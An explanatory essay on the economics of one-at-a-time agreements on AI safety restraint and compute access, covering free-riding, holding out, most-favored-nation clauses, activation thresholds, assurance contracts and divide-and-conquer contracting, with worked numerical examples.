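# Free-Riding and Holding Out in One-at-a-Time Agreements on AI Safety and Compute

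## What are sequential bilateral agreements, and what is at stake in their timing?

Sequential bilateral agreements are two-party agreements on the same subject, signed one after another, usually with one party common to all of them. The common party is the hub, and the parties it tries to sign are its partners. Economists call them the principal and the agents. The United States negotiated tariffs this way in the 1930s, signing a series of two-country deals under its Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act (Bagwell and Staiger 2016, *The Design of Trade Agreements*).

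Agreements on government testing of AI models now follow a similar pattern. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that they allow the government to examine models before and after public release. CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit new government directives, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, its parent agency. The terms given to an early signer can therefore change after it signs.

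A potential partner in such a sequence can sign now, sign later, or stay out for good. Its best choice depends on who has already signed and what it expects the hub to offer next. If many partners wait, the hub gets signatures later and has to offer more for them, and in AI safety the risky activity continues in the meantime.

Three more terms describe what the parties exchange. Restraint is a costly safety commitment, such as testing before release, slower development or outside inspection. Compute means the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models, as well as access to this hardware. A concession is anything a party gives in an agreement, such as compute access, a lower tariff or looser conditions.

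### How one signature affects everybody else

An externality is the effect of an agreement on a party that did not sign it. An outside option is what a party gets if it does not sign. Each signature has an externality on the remaining parties and so changes their outside options.

An agreement can make staying out more or less attractive to those who haven't signed. When a developer agrees to test its models for dangerous capabilities, its competitors also face a lower risk of disaster, which improves their outside option and gives them less reason to sign anything themselves. But if the developer receives a large allotment of chips when it signs, its competitors fall behind and staying out becomes less attractive. Much of what follows depends on which effect is larger in a given agreement.

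### Restraint is a public good, compute is not

Economists call a good public if it is non-excludable, meaning its owner cannot keep others from using it, and non-rivalrous, meaning one party's use does not leave less for the rest. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of disease as examples, and examine whether AI safety is another. They argue that a company bears the cost of its own safety measures, while the benefits spread to people and firms from whom it can collect nothing. Companies and states can then rely on the safety spending of others and cut their own, so the total falls short of what everyone would prefer.

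Restraint fits this description well, with two qualifications. First, some actors have enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others contribute. The political economist Mancur Olson called such actors a "privileged group". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may be in this position on AI safety, though they add that uncoordinated moves by great powers can still contribute to a race. Second, they note that some safety work also advances AI capabilities, so the developer keeps part of the benefit and needs less persuading.

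Compute passes both tests because a chip in one company's data center is not available to another, and a seller can refuse to ship it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that chips, unlike algorithms and data, are physical objects, so governments can manage their distribution through export controls and security features in their firmware. A hub that controls chips can therefore reserve them for partners that sign.

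A hub can refuse to ship a chip, but it has much weaker means of policing one it has already delivered. International proposals for governing compute depend on tools such as on-chip metering and hardware-enabled enforcement, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that these do not yet exist at the standard that governance would require. Compute access is therefore a good reward for signing an agreement but a poorer one for keeping it, unless the hub delivers the chips in installments.

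### Trading compute for restraint

An obvious approach is to offer compute in exchange for restraint. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes something similar, arguing that a share of AI resources and technology could draw in states that are not at the forefront of development. Such an exchange mixes both incentives, because the partner's restraint benefits everyone, including those who never sign, while the compute goes only to the partner.

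An example with invented numbers shows how the two interact. Suppose that when one partner restrains itself, it loses 3 units, while the hub, partner A and partner B each gain 2. If A signs, the three together gain 6, which exceeds the 3 that A loses. But A's own gain is only 2, so it declines. Now suppose the hub also offers A compute worth *x*, and gives up *x* itself to provide it. A comes out ahead if *x* is above 1 and the hub comes out ahead if *x* is below 2, so any package between 1 and 2 leaves both better off.

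Once A has signed, B enjoys 2 units of benefit for nothing. If B's restraint is worth as much as A's, then B also needs compute worth more than 1 before it will sign, and a deal is still possible. But A's signature may have changed the value of B's:

- If A's restraint has already dealt with the worst risk, B's may add only 1 unit for each party. B would then need compute worth more than 2, and the hub would pay at most 1. No deal is possible between them.
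- If restraint works only when nobody races ahead, B's signature may add 4 units for each party. B would sign without any compute at all.
- If A uses its new chips to take business worth 1 from B, and B could win that business back with chips of its own, staying out has become more expensive. The smallest package that B would accept falls from just above 1 to just above zero.

Early signatures can therefore build momentum or weaken it, depending on the kind of restraint and on how closely the partners compete. The arithmetic also leaves out the fact that chips make their owner more capable, so giving chips in exchange for restraint can add to the danger that the restraint was meant to reduce.

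### Free-riding and holding out

Free-riding means benefiting from others' commitments without making one's own. If all of a developer's competitors accept outside testing, the chance of a serious accident falls for the whole industry. The developer can then spend its own testing budget on new products, and would be content never to sign an agreement itself.

Holding out means delaying a signature that one would otherwise give, in order to get better terms or to let others sign first. For example, a state might be willing to accept inspections of its data centers in return for 50,000 chips, but refuse that offer because it expects 80,000 next year, when the hub will be anxious to sign the remaining states. In the numbers above, B free-rides if it refuses a package worth 0.8 because it would be better off staying out, and it holds out if it refuses 1.2 in the hope of getting 1.8.

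Free-riding and holding out look the same to the hub, because in both cases the partner hasn't signed, but they call for opposite responses. A better offer can win over a free-rider, but it rewards a partner that is holding out and gives the next partner a reason to hold out too.

The hub could end the waiting if it could convince everyone that its offer will never improve. That would take a commitment, an undertaking that a party cannot drop without a real legal, financial or reputational penalty. Hubs find this hard because a hub that still wants B's restraint next year will have a strong reason to raise its offer then, and B knows it. Partners can address their own uncertainty about others with a conditional commitment, which binds only if named others make or keep the same one. They can also use an activation threshold, which delays the effect of an agreement until a stated number or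 set of parties has signed. Both protect an early signer from bearing the burden alone.

A government that signs early also risks seeing a later deal between two others erode the value of the concessions it won, a problem that Staiger sets out in *Multilateral Trade Negotiations, Bilateral Opportunism and the Rules of GATT / WTO*. Writing a later agreement so that it takes value from an earlier partner is opportunism against earlier signers, which trade economists call backward stealing. *Backward Stealing and Forward Manipulation in the WTO* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) pairs it with forward manipulation, which means shaping an early agreement with later ones in mind. The most familiar form of forward manipulation is foot-dragging, or conceding little in early agreements to keep bargaining power for later.

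### The MFN clause and the MFN rule in trade

Early signers often ask for a most-favored-nation (MFN) clause, which entitles them to any better terms granted to later signers. South Korea has a qualified version for US chip tariffs. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) says the US intends to give South Korea terms "no less favorable" than those of any later agreement covering at least as much chip trade.

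The clause can be unconditional or conditional. Suppose a hub gives A 100 chips in return for inspections, and later gives B 150 chips in return for inspections and a six-month delay before each release. Under an unconditional clause, A automatically receives another 50 chips. Under a conditional clause, A receives them only if it matches B's commitments, which here means also accepting the six-month delay. The unconditional clause is simpler to apply, but it rewards A for a sacrifice that only B made. Making the clause conditional keeps the reward in line with the restraint, but leads to arguments over what counts as a match. If B makes the same commitments as A and gets more chips only by bargaining harder, A receives the extra chips under either variant.

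MFN has a broader meaning in trade law, where a tariff cut granted to one member applies to all members, whether they negotiated earlier, later or not at all. The rule is in Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty on which the World Trade Organization (WTO) is based. It bars a member from charging different tariffs on the same good from different members. Its largest exception covers preferential trade agreements, and Bagwell and Staiger count nearly 400 of those in force.

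The most-favored-nation (MFN) clause protects earlier signers, which lowers the risk of going first. The MFN rule protects them too, but it also gives others a reason to wait, because later parties can receive early concessions without giving anything in return. According to Bagwell and Staiger, critics usually regard this free-rider problem as the rule's main weakness.

The earlier numbers make the difference visible. Let A sign for compute worth 1.2. Without any clause, B can hold out for nearly 2, because the hub values B's restraint at 2. Now give A an MFN clause. If the hub grants B a package worth *y*, it must also top up A by *y* − 1.2. It therefore loses money on B's signature as soon as *y* passes 1.6. B has less to wait for, and A had no need to wait in the first place. (The clause has a cost of its own here. If B's restraint were more expensive and B truly needed 1.7, the clause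 would kill an agreement that was worth making.)

Under the trade rule, the hub would not make even the first offer in the sequence. Compute worth 1.2 offered to A would also go to B, so the hub would give up 2.4 in total for restraint that it values at 2. If it made the offer anyway, B would already have its chips and would be worse off if it also restrained itself.

Real tariff bargaining is less bleak than this, because the negotiating countries can design their cuts so that outsiders gain little. Bagwell and Staiger show in a model that if two countries balance their cuts so that world prices do not move, a third country gains no export volume from the lower tariff, though they concede that there is little evidence on this point. Even so, a negotiator who proposes "MFN treatment" in a compute agreement should say whether it covers only earlier signers or everybody, since covering everybody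 removes the reward for signing.

### What evidence there is

Over several decades, economists in contract theory and trade have built many models of a hub that bargains with one partner after another, and they have identified precisely which assumptions produce delay. Many of these models are highly simplified. *Gradualism in the GATT*, for instance, models three countries, one of which bargains with the other two in turn. Conclusions from such models are reliable only to the extent that their assumptions fit the case at hand.

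The best real-world record comes from trade. Bagwell and Staiger describe each major GATT agreement as essentially a web of bilateral exchanges, which the most-favored-nation (MFN) rule then extended to the whole membership. These negotiations ran for decades and left detailed bargaining records, so researchers can check whether countries free-rode or delayed. However, cheating is easier to detect and respond to with tariffs than with AI training runs, because a government can observe another's tariff at the border and raise its own again if the other side cheats.

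Agreements on sensitive technology, mainly chips and nuclear supply, are closer to the subject, but only a few have equal-terms clauses. Governments negotiated those few for many reasons at once, so the clause's effect is hard to isolate.

Evidence from AI itself is the thinnest. Most undertakings by developers are voluntary. The White House Accord of September 2026, for example, creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A US executive order of the same year lets federal agencies vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but developers may decline to take part, according to Newsday (2026). Among states, the New Delhi Declaration, from the 2026 summit in a series that began in Britain in 2023, stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk. *Hardware-Level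 Governance of AI Compute* judges that international proposals to govern compute are still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. A developer that can easily walk away from a pledge gives up little by signing it, so its signature is almost no evidence of whether it would wait, or stay out, if the restraint were binding and required large sacrifices.

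## Why would a party wait while others sign?

A party may wait because it does better outside a small agreement than inside a larger one. In an example with invented numbers, each of three AI developers loses 4 if it adopts restraint, but its restraint gives all three, including itself, a benefit of 3. The table lists the net results.

| Developers that adopt restraint | Each developer inside | Each developer outside | All three together |
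|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| One | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| Two | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Three | 5 | – | 15 |

A developer that restrains itself alone loses 1, so none does. (None of them is a "privileged group" of the kind that Blomquist and colleagues discuss, since that would take a cost below 3.) Two developers can do better by agreeing that each will restrain itself only if the other does. Each member then gets 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, while the outsider gets 6. If the third developer joined, all three would get 9 − 4 = 5. It therefore stays out, which leaves it 1 better off than if it joined and each member 3 worse off.

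### Two partners, each waiting for the other

The example doesn't specify which developer ends up outside the pact. Suppose one of the three is the hub and offers the same pact to the other two, A and B. The hub will sign with whichever agrees first. The first to sign gets 2 and the other gets 6, but all three get nothing until one of them signs.

Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting hurts both sides and each hopes the other will give in first. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) applies the idea to public goods that a single volunteer can supply. In its examples, somebody has to fight the dragon and some couple has to be first on the dance floor. Everybody benefits once it happens, but everybody would rather somebody else did it.

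The length of the wait depends on *r*, the discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which the parties mark down benefits that arrive later. For two identical partners the calculation runs as follows:

1. If A signs today, it gets 2. Waiting delays that 2, which costs A 2*r* for each year of waiting.
2. If B signs in the meantime, A gets 6 where it would have had 2, a gain of 4. Let *q* be the yearly rate at which B signs. A's expected gain from waiting is then 4*q* a year.
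3. If both partners always waited, neither would gain anything by it, and if both signed at once, each would regret not having waited. Identical partners therefore settle at a signing rate that makes waiting and signing equally attractive. This requires 4*q* = 2*r*, so *q* = 2*r*/(6 − 2) = *r*/2.
4. A signs at the same rate, for the same reason. The first signature arrives at a combined rate of *r*/2 + *r*/2 = *r*, so the expected delay is 1/*r*.

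At a discount rate of 10% a year, the expected delay is ten years, and at 50% it is two years. There is a 37% chance that the delay will exceed this average.

Impatient parties delay less but lose more from each year of delay, and in this example the two effects cancel. An immediate pact would be worth 10 to the three developers together, and waiting halves that value at any discount rate. The hub expects 1 instead of 2. A and B, which cause the delay, expect 2 each. Either could have had that by signing on the first day, so on average they gain nothing from waiting.

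More partners make the delay longer, because each can hope that one of several others will volunteer. With three partners the expected delay at 10% is about 13 years, and with very many it approaches 20 years.

The calculation assumes that the partners are identical and know it. If B is certain that A will never sign, B signs at once, so A has a reason to appear unwilling ever to sign, whether or not it is. If each partner knows only its own costs, the one with lower costs tends to sign first because it gains more from the pact and so loses more with each year of waiting.

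### When staying out becomes costly

Now suppose the outsider suffers a loss once the other two have signed, for instance because they stop sharing research with it or it loses access to compute. If the loss is greater than 1, staying out leaves it with less than 5, so it joins. The first partner to sign can then count on the second to follow, so both end up with 5 and neither gains by being second. A party that waits loses 5*r* a year and gains nothing, so both also sign immediately.

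With a loss of 0.9, the outsider still has 5.1 and stays out, and the expected delay at a 10% discount rate falls only from ten years to a little under eight. With a loss of 1.1, the delay disappears. Because a penalty that is slightly too weak does so little to shorten the delay, a hub that does not know its partners' costs has good reason to err on the high side. A payment of more than 1 to the last party would also bring it in, but would reward it for having been last.

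Nearly every country is phasing out the most harmful ozone-depleting substances under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which imposes a loss of this kind through sanctions on trade between parties and non-parties. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which has no mechanism to deter free-riders. The comparison makes sanctions look somewhat more powerful than they are, because by Barrett's own account industrial countries gained so much from banning these chemicals that each would have wanted to do so alone. It was harder to win over poorer countries, which required side payments, and to keep production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

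### Committing early to do little

Parties often choose how much to contribute as well as whether to sign. A party can then free-ride by moving first, committing to very little and leaving the rest to later signers. The economist Hal Varian modeled this in 1994. Suppose two developers, A and B, fund safety research that both can use. Alone, A would spend $10 million and B would spend $9 million. If they decide at the same time, A spends $10 million and B spends nothing, because A's spending is more than B would spend alone.

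If A can commit first, it commits to spending nothing, and B then spends its $9 million. A gets a tenth less research but saves its whole budget. This works only if B values the research enough. If each developer's benefit grows with the logarithm of total spending, A spends nothing as long as B alone would spend more than about 37% of what A alone would. Below that level, A pays for the research itself.

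In Varian's model, parties that commit in sequence never spend more in total than they would if they decided simultaneously. The total also depends on who commits first. If B went first, B would commit nothing and A would spend the full $10 million. A hub that wants as much research as possible should therefore let the less interested party commit first, though most negotiators would try the opposite.

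Experiments support only part of this. Simon Gächter and his co-authors found that, in one version of the game, players contributed less when they moved in turn than when they moved simultaneously, as predicted. But first movers did not gain the predicted advantage, because second movers were willing to punish those who tried to free-ride. *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010) reports an experiment in which subjects could choose when to contribute. They tended to delay, and avoided the order in which the keenest party commits early to a low amount. Waiting may therefore be a greater danger than Varian's model suggests, and early commitments to do little a smaller one. A company answerable to shareholders would also probably be less willing than a laboratory subject to punish a free-rider at its own expense.

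All of these parties know who has moved before them, and Gallice and Monzon argue that this knowledge is part of the problem. In their model, late players who know their position free-ride on early contributions, and early players foresee this and do not contribute either. A player that does not know its position may still have others to influence, so it contributes to induce them to do the same. A hub could use this effect by negotiating with all partners in confidence and announcing the signatures together, but frontier AI is such a small industry that the partners would probably find out about each other anyway.

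### Why self-enforcing agreements stay small

No court can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or stay in one. An agreement among states must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each party has its own interest in complying. Economists have worked out how large such agreements can become, mostly for agreements on pollution.

By the usual test, a coalition is stable if no member can gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider can gain by joining (external stability). Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, trace this test to a 1983 paper by d'Aspremont and others on price cartels. In the three-developer example, the pact of two meets both conditions. Leaving would end restraint and reduce a member's payoff from 2 to 0, and joining would reduce the outsider's payoff from 6 to 5. The pact of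 three is not internally stable, because a member could raise its payoff from 5 to 6 by leaving.

Barrett's 1998 model generalizes this. Let *c* be the cost of restraint to the party that adopts it and *d* the benefit to each party. A group of *k* signatories gains from restraint only if *dk* is greater than *c*. In the simplest case, where outsiders enjoy the same benefit as members, the stable number of signatories is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*. In the example, *c*/*d* is 4/3, so the stable number is 2. Without a second signatory, there is no restraint. A third adds only its own restraint, which brings it a benefit of 3 at a cost of 4.

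The formula does not depend on the total number of parties. Barrett uses the same cost and benefit for five countries, and again two sign and three free-ride. If restraint instead costs a country 149 and gives every country a benefit of 1, a treaty among 150 countries is stable, and each gains 150 − 149 = 1. With a cost of 4 and a benefit of 3, full cooperation among 150 countries would be worth 446 to each, yet only two would sign. Barrett concludes that the international system can sustain the least cooperation when countries have the most to gain from it.

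Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had similarly found with two other models that when many countries share a resource, these agreements can do little to improve on what countries would do without them. Carraro and Siniscalco (1991), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, required a coalition to be both stable and profitable, meaning that members do better than with no agreement. They too found that only a small number of countries cooperate. Larger coalitions were stable where countries' environments depend little on each other, but in those cases an outsider also has less to gain from others' efforts.

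Signatories can enlarge a coalition by paying others to join, but according to the version published in 1993, this requires some form of commitment. In the example, the two members would each gain 3 if the third developer joined, so they could easily pay it the 1 it would lose by joining. After paying, each would have about 4.5 but could get 6 by leaving, so the payment works only if both have committed to stay.

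Later models have mostly confirmed that stable coalitions are small. According to Grabisch and colleagues, early studies typically found stable coalitions of two or three members, and a common later version of the model allows at most four, however many countries there are. Larger coalitions are possible when countries differ, but their members contribute little to the common effort. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that an agreement achieves much.

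These results assume that each additional party's restraint is worth the same as the last, which may not be true for AI. If restraint works only when nobody races ahead, the last signature is worth the most, and the last of three developers might join without further inducement. The number of parties also matters. A coalition of two is negligible among 200 countries, but two of the three leading developers could cover most of the risk.

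Barrett also separates the decision to join from the decision to comply. The worst a member can do by cheating is behave as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to stop it leaving will also stop it cheating. In his model, compliance therefore needs no further enforcement once the agreement has deterred free-riding. But he assumes that everyone can observe what everyone else does. A developer that can train an AI model in secret has a third option, which is to sign and cheat, and inspectors have to prevent that separately.

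### Activation thresholds and whether to believe them

The main remedy for waiting is an activation threshold, under which the pact takes effect only once all three developers have signed. Each developer then gets 5 if all three sign and 0 if any refuses, so none can get the outsider's 6 by staying out while the others sign.

This holds only if the others stick to the threshold after a refusal. Suppose the hub and B have signed and A refuses. The hub and B get nothing if they stick to the threshold, but 2 each if they drop it and form a pact of two. They prefer the pact, and A can foresee this, so it refuses and waits for its 6.

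Barrett treats this as a general limit on treaties. Parties that can meet to write an agreement can also meet to rewrite it, so a threat is credible only if those who must carry it out would not all prefer to drop it. In the example, two developers would have no reason to go on without the third only if the cost of restraint were at least 6. At a cost of 7, a pact of two loses each member 1 and a pact of three gains each member 2, so all three sign. The threat is now credible, but the pact of three is worth only 6 in total, whereas even the pact of two was worth 10 at a cost of 4.

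However, the threat does not need to last forever. The hub and B would need time to scrap the threshold and agree on a new pact, and A would have nothing in the meantime, so A would be choosing between 5 today and 6 later. At a discount rate of 10%, A does better to sign today if the new pact would take more than about 1.8 years. At 50%, a delay of a little over four months is enough. A threshold in a ratified treaty is more believable than one in an informal pledge because legislatures would have to amend the treaty. The drawback is that a refusal for an unrelated reason, such as a change of government, would block the agreement for just as long.

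Whether a party refuses to sign depends heavily on what it expects the others to do. Grabisch and colleagues describe two extremes in the literature. In the standard stability test, a party that leaves assumes that the rest of the coalition will carry on unchanged. Other researchers assume that a single exit destroys the whole agreement, in which case an agreement among all countries can hold. In a middle approach, each party works out who else would leave or join after its exit. In the three-developer example, A reaches the same answer as in the standard test, because the remaining pact of two is stable.

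Barrett infers that in most cases a treaty's threshold, the minimum number of parties needed for it to take effect, helps parties to coordinate and does not deter free-riding. He notes that most treaties end up with more parties than the minimum. If the minimum were there to make each signature decisive, parties beyond it would have no reason to join.

### Assurance contracts

Coordination is still useful, because some parties hold back for fear of acting alone. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates this fear from free-riding with the example of a town that must build a dike against a flood. A resident who works alone loses 100, and the town floods anyway. If everybody works, each resident gains 900. A resident who stays home while the others finish the dike gains 950.

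An assurance contract is a commitment that takes effect only if enough people accept it. If the mayor promises that work will start only once there are enough volunteers to finish it, no volunteer risks losing 100. But a resident still gets 950 by staying home and 900 by volunteering, so the free-rider problem remains. If the mayor instead promises that work will start only if every resident volunteers, anyone who stays home gets nothing, so it is rational for everyone to accept.

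Even then, it is also rational for everyone to refuse. If a resident expects one neighbor to refuse, volunteering is pointless, and if volunteering takes even a small effort, such as a walk to the town hall, refusing is strictly better. If the neighbor reasons the same way, both refuse, as each expected the other to. Similarly, each of the three developers might decline to spend months negotiating because it expects another to walk away.

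Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, in which an organizer pays those who accepted if too few others did. Suppose a sponsor promises 0.5 to each developer that signs if the pact fails to reach three signatures. A developer that signs then gets 5 if the pact succeeds and 0.5 if it fails, while one that refuses gets 0, provided the threshold holds. Signing is better whatever the others do, so expecting others to refuse is no longer a reason to refuse. If all three sign, the sponsor pays nothing.

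The payment does not make the threshold more credible, since A can still refuse in the hope that the others will go ahead without it. A sponsor could address this by extending Tabarrok's scheme to promise each signatory more than 2 if the pact fails, on condition that the signatories do not form a smaller pact instead. The hub and B would then rather take the money than proceed without A, so A could no longer expect to get 6 by waiting. The sponsor would have to convince everyone that it could pay and would enforce the condition.

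If the threshold is lowered to two, each developer again has a reason to wait for the other two to sign. Tabarrok shows that when a contract needs fewer signatures than there are parties, just enough parties accept and the others free-ride, and any of the parties could be among those that accept. With three developers there are three possible pairs, and the contract doesn't determine which pair signs.

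These contracts are weaker still when the organizer doesn't know how much each party values the good. Tabarrok calculates that with many parties, whose valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a profit-seeking organizer would require about half of them to accept. The contract would then succeed only half the time.

There is some laboratory evidence that people contribute more when they know that others must match them. Kurzban (2001) describes 1994 experiments by Chen and Komorita in which subjects pledged part of their money in advance. In one version, a pledge bound everybody in the group to the same amount, and contributions reached as much as 73% of what subjects had. No developer or state can bind another just by pledging, so this is better evidence that people dislike contributing alone than that a voluntary scheme would produce similar contributions.

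### Using the length of an agreement as a threat

A threat is more credible when carrying it out serves the interests of those who make it. In Battaglini and Harstad's 2016 model, the length of the agreement provides such a threat. Countries in the model pollute and invest in green technology, and the agreement can limit pollution but cannot specify investment. This creates a hold-up problem. A country that has invested heavily can cut emissions cheaply, so the others ask it for deeper cuts at the next round of talks. If those talks are soon, countries invest less.

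A long agreement encourages investment by postponing the next talks, but the members want one only if most of the important countries have joined. If a country stays out, the rest prefer to sign a short agreement, because they expect that country to return to the talks and a long agreement would lock them into a coalition that is too small. The country that stayed out then faces a period of lower investment by everybody, which makes free-riding less attractive. Battaglini and Harstad find that this can lead to significant participation and, under certain conditions, even the best outcome for all countries together.

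The hub could use the same logic in the three-developer example. If A refuses, the hub and B can put pressure on A by signing for one year instead of ten, without giving up restraint altogether. Whether this hurts A enough depends on how much A would have gained from what the others build under a long agreement, such as better methods for testing models.

Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) find a limit to the threat of a short agreement by adding a second clean technology that takes effect sooner after countries invest in it. Countries do not underinvest in this faster technology when an agreement is about to end. If it is cheap enough, the hold-up problem no longer matters, a short agreement is no longer a punishment, and participation is no longer significant. For AI, the threat is therefore likely to be stronger where restraint relies on slow investments, such as secure chips and monitored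 data centers, than where it relies on testing software that a developer can write in a few months.

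## How does the order of signing change the price and the delay?

So far the hub has mostly offered every partner the same terms. It could instead pay some partners more than others and choose the order in which it approaches them. Economists study these choices as contracting with externalities, because each contract the hub signs also changes the remaining partners' outside options.

### Too little agreement, or too much

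Segal (1999) showed in *Contracting with Externalities* that corporate takeovers, exclusive dealing and contributions to public goods all have this structure. In his basic model, the hub commits to a separate public offer for each partner, and the partners accept or refuse at the same time. The hub pays each partner just enough to match its outside option, which is what the partner would get if it alone refused. The hub's profit is therefore the total gain of all parties minus the sum of the partners' outside options.

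If the outside options don't depend on who else signs, the hub earns most by choosing the agreement with the largest total gain. Otherwise it has a reason to distort the agreement:

- If signatures make staying out more attractive, the hub tends to sign too few partners. Part of what each signature achieves goes to parties who would have received it anyway, and the hub can't charge them for it.
- If signatures make staying out less attractive, the hub tends to sign too many, because each one lets it pay the others less.

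Restraint often belongs in the first group. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that one partner's restraint gives the hub and both partners 2 each, but that the partner gives up 4.5 instead of 3. The total benefit of 6 is still more than the partner gives up. But the partner won't sign unless it gets compute worth 2.5, and the hub gains only 2 from the restraint, so nobody signs.

For the second group, suppose that each partner loses 4 by signing and 3 if it is the only one left out, perhaps because the other two stop sharing research with it. If neither signs, neither loses anything. The hub gains 3 from each signature. If both sign, the partners lose 8 in total and the hub gains 6, so the three together would do better with no agreement. However, once A signs, B loses 3 by staying out and 4 by signing, so a payment of 1 is enough to get B to sign. The same is true of A if B signs. The hub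 could pay each partner 1 and gain 4 overall, while each partner would end up 3 worse off.

Segal's result on too few and too many signatures requires the total gain to depend only on how much the partners agree to in total. In his counterexample, the gain depends on who agrees to what, and the hub obtains too much agreement even though outsiders benefit. This limits how well the result applies to AI, where restraint by a leading developer is worth more than restraint by a small one.

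*Contracting with Externalities* studies a single round of offers. *Contracting with externalities and outside options* (2006) finds a similar condition for efficiency when bargaining continues over time. The outcome is efficient if outside options do not depend on what others do and the parties avoid coordination failures, but it may be inefficient if outside options do depend on others.

### Paying the first partner more

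The offer of 1 to each partner can fail because each may refuse if it expects the other to. If A expects B to refuse, A would get 1 − 4 = −3 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so it refuses too. The same is true for B. Both partners prefer the outcome in which both refuse, since each gets 0 instead of −3. Segal's 1999 analysis assumes that they settle on the outcome the hub likes best, but they have good reason not to.

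The hub can remove the doubt by making unequal offers, a method that economists call "divide and conquer":

1. It offers A 4, which covers the whole cost of signing. A loses nothing by accepting, even if B refuses.
2. B can see that A will accept. B now loses 3 if it stays out, so an offer of 1 is enough.

The hub pays 5 in total and gains 1. In practice it would pay slightly more than 4 and 1, so that each partner strictly prefers to sign. If it had to make equal offers that the partners were sure to accept, it would pay each of them 4, or 8 in total.

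Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studies the effects of banning the hub from offering different partners different terms, or from steering them toward the outcome it prefers. Either ban reduces the amount of agreement if partners are keener to sign when others sign, as they are here, but has little or no effect if they are less keen to sign when others do. Segal finds that both bans typically reduce inefficiency. In the example, a hub that had to pay 8 for signatures worth 6 would make no offer, and the partners would be better off. Promising earlier signers equal terms can similarly rule out unequal offers.

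The hub's total payment also depends on which partner gets the good offer. Suppose that A would lose 3 from being excluded and B would lose 2. If the hub wins over A first, it pays 4 to A and 2 to B, or 6 in total. If it wins over B first, it pays 4 to B and 1 to A, or 5 in total. It should therefore save the poor offer for the partner that would lose more from exclusion.

Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, derives the best ranking for a large class of such problems. When partners contribute to a public good, the hub should start with those who value the good least, however important their contributions are. In Chan's model all partners answer at the same time, so the ranking describes the order in which they can reason their way to accepting. Chan also finds that these offers are the hub's best choice under a wide range of beliefs about how partners will behave,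 not only extremely pessimistic ones.

A hub can get both signatures for even less if each partner's payment can depend on whether the other signs. If the contract pays a partner 4 when it is the only signer and 1 when both sign, signing is no worse than refusing, whatever the other partner does. Both sign, the hub pays 2, and each partner loses 3. This contract resembles Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract, but here it leaves the partners worse off.

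Segal shows that a hub with complete freedom to write such contracts would choose the outcome with the largest total gain, because it could threaten to give anyone who refused the worst available treatment. In this example, it would sign neither partner and charge each of them 3 for a promise not to sign the other alone. The threats stop working in a large group if each reply has a small chance of being lost, because no single partner's answer then has much effect on the outcome. This gives little protection when there are only two or three leading developers.

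### Offers that other partners cannot see

B accepts 1 because it can see that A has an offer worth taking. If the hub negotiates in private, B can't see A's offer and must rely on what the hub says. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium when offers are private and partners hold "passive beliefs", meaning that a partner who receives a surprising offer still assumes the others received the offers it expected them to get.

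Private talks also expose earlier signers to opportunism. In an example adapted from Segal, a hub supplies chips to two partners, A and B, that sell computing services, and the price of the service is 100 minus the number of chips in use. Total revenue is highest when 50 chips are in use, at 50 × 50 = 2,500. A signs for 20 chips, expecting B to take 30. Once A has signed, however, the hub and B earn the most together if B takes 40. The price then falls from 50 to 40. B's revenue rises from 1,500 to 1,600, while A's falls from 1,000 to 800.

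A can foresee this, so it will pay less for its 20 chips. In Segal's model, the hub therefore never does better with private offers than by publicly committing to its offers. Secrecy may still help against free-riding, as in Gallice and Monzon's model. A hub that sells compute has more to lose from secrecy than one that only asks for restraint, because extra chips for B take business from A, while extra restraint by B does not.

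### Approaching partners one at a time

When the hub approaches partners in turn, the first partner also has to consider how the hub will respond to a refusal. In the earlier example, signing costs 4, exclusion costs 3, and each signature is worth 3 to the hub. Here, the hub makes each partner only one offer. If A refuses, the hub would have to pay B 4 for a signature worth 3, so it gives up and A loses nothing. A can therefore insist on 4, after which B signs for 1.

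Now suppose each signature is worth 5 to the hub. If A refuses, the hub will still pay B 4, and A will lose 3. So A accepts 1, and then B does too. The hub gets both signatures for 2, although it values them more than before. A partner's price depends heavily on whether the hub would continue without that partner.

Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, study this problem with many partners. They assume that a partner's outside option is better when more partners remain unsigned, and they rule out coordination failures. If the hub cannot return to a partner that has refused, the only equilibrium has two phases. The hub first makes good offers, on varying terms, to several partners at once. It then approaches the rest one by one with much worse offers, close to the lowest outside option any partner could have. A partner does badly by waiting here, unlike in the war of attrition,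 where the last to sign does best.

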